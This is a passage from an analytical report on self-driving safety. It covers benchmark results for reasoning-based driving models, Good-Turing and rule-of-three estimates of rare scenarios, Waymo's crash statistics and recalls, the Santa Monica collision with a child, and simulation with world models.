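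The researchers added these parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and averaged the success rate over familiar and unfamiliar routes. The driving model alone had a success rate of 63.4%. Adding the rules cut collisions by almost four-fifths but lowered the success rate to 60.0%, because the car often braked and stayed stopped. Better detection raised it to 74.0%, and the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%. Choosing the manoeuvres at random instead of with the vision-language model gave only 73.0%, so the model contributed to the improvement.

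Setting the rules involves the same trade-off between crashing and blocking the road that robotaxis face in cities. In a test on 34 routes, the researchers made the rules strict enough to eliminate collisions. The car then ran out of time on 12 routes, compared with two at the normal setting.

Reasoning was only part of the improvement. SparseDriveV2 normally uses only cameras, but AutoAgent0 added lidar, radar and map data. The researchers also trained new detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, and did not measure how much of the gain came from these detectors. A fair test of reasoning would give the driving model the same extra sensors and detectors, then compare its drop on unseen scenes with and without the vision-language model.

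### Is reasoning now the bottleneck?

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) argues that the main limit on self-driving cars is shifting from perception to reasoning. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, a car should infer that a child may follow, then slow down before any child is in view. The survey also argues that rule-based systems and purely data-driven models are both too rigid for many of the hardest scenes.

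PlanT 2.0's results support part of this argument, because it drove into objects even though it was given their exact positions. But perception still matters, since AutoAgent0's average success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3% when the researchers gave it the simulator's exact description of each scene.

The stronger claim that reasoning matters more than further data is harder to defend, because a model has to learn to reason about driving from driving data. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models choose a car's steering and speed actions in recorded real-world scenes. Two general-purpose models chose correctly in only 13% and 18% of the scenes. The same models reached 66% and 71% after training on driving examples, which connected their general knowledge to the right actions.

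Yang and colleagues' complete system reached 80.1% accuracy. It sends simple scenes to a fast process that chooses an action directly, and complex ones to a slower process that first writes out its reasoning. On six small sets of long-tail scenes from other sources, average accuracy fell to 65.5%. Accuracy was lowest on scenes that required reading traffic signs (56.9%) and scenes with rain or snow and poor visibility (59.7%).

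The software that chooses between the two processes also became less reliable, wrongly sending 6.7% of complex scenes to the fast process in the original test but 25.1% in the long-tail sets. A car can't benefit from slower reasoning if its software fails to detect that a scene requires it, and the same weakness limits novelty detectors. The original and long-tail sets were not matched pairs, so the long-tail scenes may have been harder as well as less familiar. The test was also open-loop, so it does not show what would have happened after a wrong choice.

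Delay is another obstacle. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to produce a path on one graphics processor, and a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 45 metres in that time. The simulation ran it 20 times per simulated second, so each simulated second would have needed about 50 seconds of computing. Gao and colleagues had not tried to make it faster. BLUE cut SimLingo's average delay from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds by skipping most of the text, and Yang and colleagues' system averaged 0.43 seconds.

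AutoAgent0 needs its vision-language model less often, but requests to the two best-performing models typically took more than four seconds. CARLA paused during requests for recovery manoeuvres, so other traffic did not move while the car waited. The paper acknowledges that its safety gains therefore do not show that the system would protect a car during the same delay on the road. A real car would need fast software to keep it safe while it waited, and the scene might have changed by the time the answer arrived.

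### When the explanation does not match the driving

A written explanation could help engineers see why a car made a mistake, but only if it reflects what determined the car's path. In one Fail2Drive test, a small group of people walks along the lane ahead. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and its car hit someone in 87% of cases. Its text often referred to a car or cyclist that did not exist. An engineer who read only the text would find a sensible reason for slowing down, but no mention of the pedestrians.

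A model can also generate the right instruction and still drive badly. Gao and colleagues show a scene in which both SteerVLA and SimLingo generated an instruction to slow down behind a blue vehicle. SteerVLA slowed immediately, but SimLingo braked late and crashed.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce such contradictions with a set of fixed rules. A model fails their check if, for example, it describes an obstacle in the car's path but chooses not to slow down. After ordinary training on driving examples, their base model passed in 62% of complex scenes. When they also rewarded consistency during training, the pass rate rose to 97%. It averaged only 85% on the long-tail sets, so the explanations were less dependable in unfamiliar scenes, where engineers would most want to read them.

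Even when a model's explanation matches its action, the explanation may not have caused the action. The model could have learned to write text that fits the action it was going to choose anyway. Researchers could test this by changing the written reasoning while keeping the image the same, and checking whether the path changes.

Learning to reason may still help a model that does not write anything while driving. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 difficult 20-second clips from the driving logs of the robotaxi company Motional and added descriptions of each scene, reasons for the driver's decision, and the likely consequences of other choices. Training on these notes improved a model's planning even when the researchers switched off its text output. Together with BLUE's results, this suggests that language may be more useful for training a driving model than for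 guiding it while it drives. Using language only in training would also avoid much of the delay caused by generating text on the road. But this approach depends on people checking thousands of examples, so it is hardly an alternative to collecting data.

### How far the results apply to commercial robotaxis

Fail2Drive's percentages are not estimates of how commercial robotaxis perform. Every unfamiliar route in the benchmark contains a staged problem, whereas most stretches of real road do not. The research models also learned from a limited set of simulated scenes, while Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and training data from a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

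Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation but argue that a system has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust on real roads. That claim is too strong for a commercial system, which might fail in CARLA only because the simulator's graphics look unlike anything its cameras have recorded.

The printed wall result is probably the least likely to carry over to real robotaxis. A simple rule to brake for any solid object in the car's path would prevent the crash, even if the software couldn't identify the object. Cruise's software had something similar in 2023, when it braked for a pedestrian it could no longer classify. AutoAgent0's checks also stopped the simulated car in front of a wall in one of the paper's examples.

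The roadworks result is more relevant, because a rule to brake for solid objects would not keep a car out of a coned-off lane. A company with far more recordings probably has examples of many more layouts than the research models were trained on, but its software could still come to rely on one sign or pattern of cones if it nearly always accompanies a closure. Fail2Drive cannot show whether this happened at Waymo, but it shows that a model can have this weakness even if it handles the standard version perfectly, and that changing one object at a time can expose it.

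## Waymo's growing fleet: why more miles and simulated scenes do not exhaust the rare ones

Waymo had about 700 cars on the road in early 2025 and nearly 4,000 in August 2026, according to The Star. Its November recalls covered 4,488 cars. The company filed three recalls in the 22 months before December 2025 and at least five in the following 12 months.

Waymo's claim that its rate of edge cases is falling can still be true if the company counts incidents per mile and its critics count them per month.

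### More crashes, fewer per mile

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). The number rose because the cars drove much further. The company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

These figures include every reported collision, however minor, so they are a poor measure of how the software handles unusual scenes. Of the 186 crashes reported in the county in 2026 through 5 October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stationary, and just over 80% caused no apparent injury. Waymo has not published a rate for edge cases or explained what it counts as one.

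### How often a fleet meets something new

A simple model shows why the count and the rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose that unusual situations come in distinct types, that each mile brings type *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that no mile brings more than one type. After *n* miles, the chance that the fleet has still not met type *i* is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Multiplying this by the chance of meeting it on the next mile, and adding up all the types, gives

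*chance that the next mile brings a new type = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ*

Common types add almost nothing to the sum because the fleet has nearly always encountered them already, while types much rarer than one in *n* miles add almost their full probability. The result therefore depends on the combined probability of all the very rare types.

Nobody knows the individual probabilities, but there is a way to estimate the sum without them. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate uses *N₁*, the number of types that the fleet has met exactly once:

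*chance that the next mile brings a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ n*

The chance that the next mile brings a new type of situation is roughly the number of types met exactly once divided by the number of miles driven. If *pᵢ* is the chance of meeting type *i* in any given mile, the expected number of types met exactly once in *n* miles is Σ *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that by *n* gives almost Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, which is the chance of meeting a new type in the next mile. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles and met 100 types exactly once, it should expect a new type about every two million miles. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, according to a Waymo safety update, so at that rate they would meet about two new types a week. Waymo could calculate its own rate from its records, but the answer would depend on whether its engineers counted, say, a shallow flood and a deep one as the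 same type.

To see what happens as a fleet grows, suppose that *pᵢ* falls as 1/*i*², so that the tenth most common type is 100 times rarer than the first. If *pᵢ* = *c*/*i*², where *c* is a constant, the fleet has probably met the types more common than one in *n* miles, which are those numbered up to about √(*cn*). The remaining types have a combined probability of about

*c ÷ √(cn) = √(c/n)*

Driving four times as many miles in total therefore halves the chance that the next mile brings a new type of situation. If the fleet's weekly mileage grows 5.7-fold over the same period, as the number of cars did between early 2025 and August 2026, the fleet still meets about 2.9 times as many new types per week (5.7 ÷ 2).

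This is an illustration, and the 2.9 depends on the assumed tail. The table shows the same calculation for tails that fall more slowly or more quickly.

| How *pᵢ* falls | New types per mile, after four times the total miles | New types per week, with 5.7 times the weekly miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*i*¹·² | 79% of the earlier rate | 4.5 times as many |
| 1/*i*² | 50% | 2.9 times as many |
| 1/*i*³ | 40% | 2.3 times as many |

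*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes driving scenes as Zipfian, meaning that their probability falls roughly as 1/*i*. That would be closest to the first row, but the paper assumes this shape without measuring it. In all three rows, the rate falls and the weekly count rises. With the 1/*i*² tail, the fleet's total mileage would have to grow about 33-fold to offset a 5.7-fold rise in weekly miles.

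### Koopman's two kinds of fleet

The argument that a long tail of rare situations limits what test driving can achieve predates Waymo's expansion. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that a company might never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they appear. In October 2018, Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* gave two examples in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

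| | Few surprises, each fairly common | Many surprises, each very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type appears | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Types met in a billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those types | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two fleets fail equally often at the start. After a billion miles, the first has fixed nearly all of its problems and the second has hardly improved. Over the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by the end of June 2026, the first fleet would encounter about 93% of its surprise types and the second about 0.3%.

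The two fleets would differ in their Good-Turing count, the number of failure types seen exactly once. Without any repairs, each fleet would have about 271 failures in 271.3 million miles. In the first fleet, only about 18 types would appear exactly once, because most would have repeated. In the second, nearly every failure would be the only one of its type.

Waymo's best-known failures have happened more than once. Its cars drove into floods in several cities, passed at least two dozen stopped school buses and repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. These problems look more like those in the first column, where repairs should help. But repeated failures are also more likely to attract attention and lead to a recall, so public cases are poor evidence of how many one-off failures Waymo has had.

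### Why one encounter may not be enough

The model is too pessimistic about new scenes, because a network can handle one that resembles scenes in its training data. But the model also counts every situation the fleet has met as handled, which is too optimistic.

Engineers first have to find the rare encounters in the fleet's recordings. The fleet records far more video than people can watch, and if a car drove through a strange scene without braking hard, there may be nothing to flag it. Guillen-Perez tried to automate the search. A detector lists possible objects in each image, including doubtful ones, then several vision-language models describe the hazards and another model reconciles their descriptions. In a test on a public driving dataset, the system found 96.6% of the relevant items, compared with 47.5% for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. The system still needs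 a description of what to look for, so it is better at finding more examples of a known problem than at discovering a new one.

A repair can also cause a new fault, which Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call "fault reinjection" in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In the second column of the table, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 repairs remove one failure per 100 million miles. A single new fault that appears once every 100 million miles would cancel that improvement. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced a new fault that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

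The model also assumes that each mile is independent and that the probabilities stay the same, but expansion into new cities changes them. Koopman lists local situations such as chairs that residents put in the street to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a custom that lets a driver turning left go first when the light changes. A car could drive millions of miles in Phoenix without encountering either.

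A fleet's miles aren't independent, because storms and holidays affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween. A fleet may meet few new situations for months and then meet the same one hundreds of times in an evening, before engineers can respond.

### Waymo's safety record

This does not mean that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on average. Waymo publishes a comparison of the two that covers all 271.3 million of those miles.

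| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

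The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo calculates the uncertainty with an exact Poisson method, which is standard for small counts. For three crashes, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

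The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). There were 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

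In IIHS's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both results can be right, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and studied far fewer miles, but the size of the advantage depends on what researchers count.

### What the critics dispute

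In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who were not convinced that they are. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, whereas people also drive on faster roads. This is a good objection to comparisons with all American driving, but a weaker one to Waymo's comparison, which excludes freeways from the human figures and adjusts for location.

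Koopman pointed out that robotaxis spend much of their time empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo's cars still drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). These empty miles must lower the injury count somewhat, but they cannot explain why Waymo's cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, who are outside the car either way.

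There is less evidence about deaths than about any other outcome. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman told Zipper that this was a higher rate per mile than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles. But at that average, 127 million miles would bring about 1.6 deaths, which is too close to two to show a real difference. By the same Poisson method, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about 85% below the average to four and a half times the average. Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that Waymo had driven too few miles to settle the question.

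Koopman thinks a clear comparison will need about two billion miles. At four million a week, Waymo would get there in a little over eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. But he also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since the new version may be safer or more dangerous than the old one. If companies followed this rule strictly, it would be practically impossible to reach two billion miles on one version. A reasonable compromise is to treat the old record as evidence about the company's engineering and testing, and to check each new version for failures that the update could have introduced.

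### Why a good average can hide bad failures

A robotaxi can have a low average crash rate and still perform terribly in a rare scene. Suppose that one mile in a million has deep water on the road, and that a robotaxi has an injury crash on one in ten of those miles, compared with one in 1,000 for a human driver. It would then be 100 times worse than a human driver in floods, but floods would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to its overall rate. If Waymo's rate rose by that amount, from 0.67 to 0.77, it would still be 80% lower than the rate for human drivers, instead of 82% lower.

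Most of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls, such as passing stopped school buses, caused no crash, so they would not appear in this comparison.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge in which a pickup fell off the freeway. This is reasonable because police records do not list untouched vehicles either, and counting such crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison. But the comparison then omits one of the main ways a badly placed stop can hurt people.

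The mileage table covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, and their totals add up to the full 271.3 million miles. Newer markets therefore seem to be missing, including San Antonio, where a Waymo was swept into a creek.

### How much a clean record can prove

Even without a single failure, a fleet needs many encounters with a scene before anyone can be confident that it handles the scene well. If the car fails in a fraction *f* of encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

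*(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to 271.3 million miles, on the generous assumption that the fleet never failed.

| How often the scene occurs | Encounters | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 miles | About 27,000 | 0.01% |
| Every million miles | About 271 | 1.1% |
| Every 10 million miles | About 27 | 11% |
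| Every 100 million miles | About 3 | 63%, by the exact formula |

A perfect record would be strong evidence that the cars can handle the first kind of scene, but almost no evidence that they can handle the last. Software updates also limit the evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a company relying on road testing alone has to restart its mileage count after every fix, because the fix may have broken something. If a version stays in use for two months at four million miles a week, the fleet will meet a one-in-a-million-miles scene about 35 times. Even if it never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate in that scene is almost 9%.

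In 2016, the research organisation RAND concluded that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars could take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles of driving, depending on the safety claim. So many miles are needed because crashes are rare per mile. Human drivers cause a large number of crashes only because Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year.

A company can learn more about rare scenes by staging them than by waiting for them. On a closed track, it can repeat the same lane closure 300 times in a few weeks. If the car never fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, but only for closures like the ones on the track.

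### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

Robotaxis very seldom hit children, but the scene that leads to such a collision is familiar. Drivers learn to expect children to run out from between parked cars, and any developer would include such scenes in its training and tests. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that its software usually responds well to people on foot. In this case the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and Waymo says a person could not have stopped as quickly.

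The harder question is whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Over a fixed distance, a given braking force takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Here that amount was 17² − 6², so the highest speed from which the car could have stopped in time was

*√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph*

With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child, while one travelling at the street's 25 mph limit would have hit the child at about 19 mph. This calculation leaves out the car's reaction time, during which a slower car would also have covered less ground. The Waymo was driving well below the limit, but slightly too fast to avoid a collision. According to Understanding AI, a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away.

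NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and how it responded after the impact. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion by early December.

If the software made a mistake, it was probably in how it used clues from the surroundings. The crossing guard, the time of day and the double-parked cars all suggested that a child might be hidden from view. The training data may have contained too few scenes in which such clues meant the car should slow down. Or the software may have detected the risk but given it too little weight in planning. If the car approached just as fast in a simulation without the guard and the parked cars, the software was not using those clues.

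Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or have to give up control are "very regular" for human drivers. The Santa Monica street fits his description, since school drop-off happens every weekday. A company that searched its recordings only for bizarre scenes would overlook it.

### Creating scenes that no car has recorded

Simulation lets a company practise a rare scene without waiting for it to happen. The simplest method is to replay a road recording with one detail changed. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original did, the vehicles behind it have to brake too, so the simulator needs its own model of how other people drive. Victor told Zipper that every major update is tested on the road and in "advanced simulations".

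In February 2026, Waymo announced a more flexible tool, the Waymo World Model. A world model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of video to predict how a scene will develop, including how it will respond to the car's movements. Waymo based its version on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the road layout, choose the car's actions or describe what they want in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac.

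The possible benefit is large. Engineers can generate thousands of versions of a scene that the fleet has met once, which raises its share of the training data from almost nothing to whatever they choose. They can also prepare for scenes that the fleet has never met. Suppose engineers think of 60% of the new situations that the cars will encounter, weighted by how often each occurs, and that simulated practice teaches the software to handle 80% of those. Then

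*share of new situations still unhandled = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%*

With the 1/*i*² tail, a fleet would have to drive almost four times as many miles for the same reduction. Both percentages are invented, but each corresponds to a real limit.

The first limit of simulation is that it "only tests things you have thought of", as Koopman's 2018 slides warn. Software can now generate scenes by combining objects, weather and road layouts at random, or by using suggestions from a language model. This should find many combinations that people would overlook, such as unusual arrangements of cones and trucks at a lane closure. It will also produce an enormous number of scenes that never happen, so engineers have to decide which ones matter. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman still considers it infeasible to train on enough edge cases, particularly when the context changes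 what the car should do. One of his examples is a pedestrian who is standing but moving at 20 mph, presumably on an electric scooter.

The second limit is accuracy. A generated flood can look convincing even if the water has no definite depth, but the depth determines whether the car should stop. If the simulated car drives through safely when a real one would float, the software will learn to keep going. The generated lidar data has to be accurate as well.

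People and vehicles in the simulation must also behave as they would on the road. A world model learns their behaviour from recordings, so it too can be wrong about behaviour that is rare in them. If those recordings included no tow like the one in Phoenix, the model might show the pickup swinging into line behind the truck. The driving software would then pass the test by making the same wrong prediction it made on the road.

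Waymo announced the World Model, which had generated a scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, about two months before the San Antonio car drove into high water. The company has not disclosed whether it had used generated floods to train or test that car's software. After generating a flood, engineers still have to specify the right response and confirm that the software has learned it without getting worse at something else.

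Waymo could test how far to trust the simulator by recreating scenes its cars have already met. If the software that failed in San Antonio also drives into the simulated flood, and the software that handled a wet street correctly does so again in simulation, the simulator is reproducing the differences that affect how the software drives. Waymo would need to keep those scenes out of the world model's training data, or the test would measure only how well the model has memorized them.
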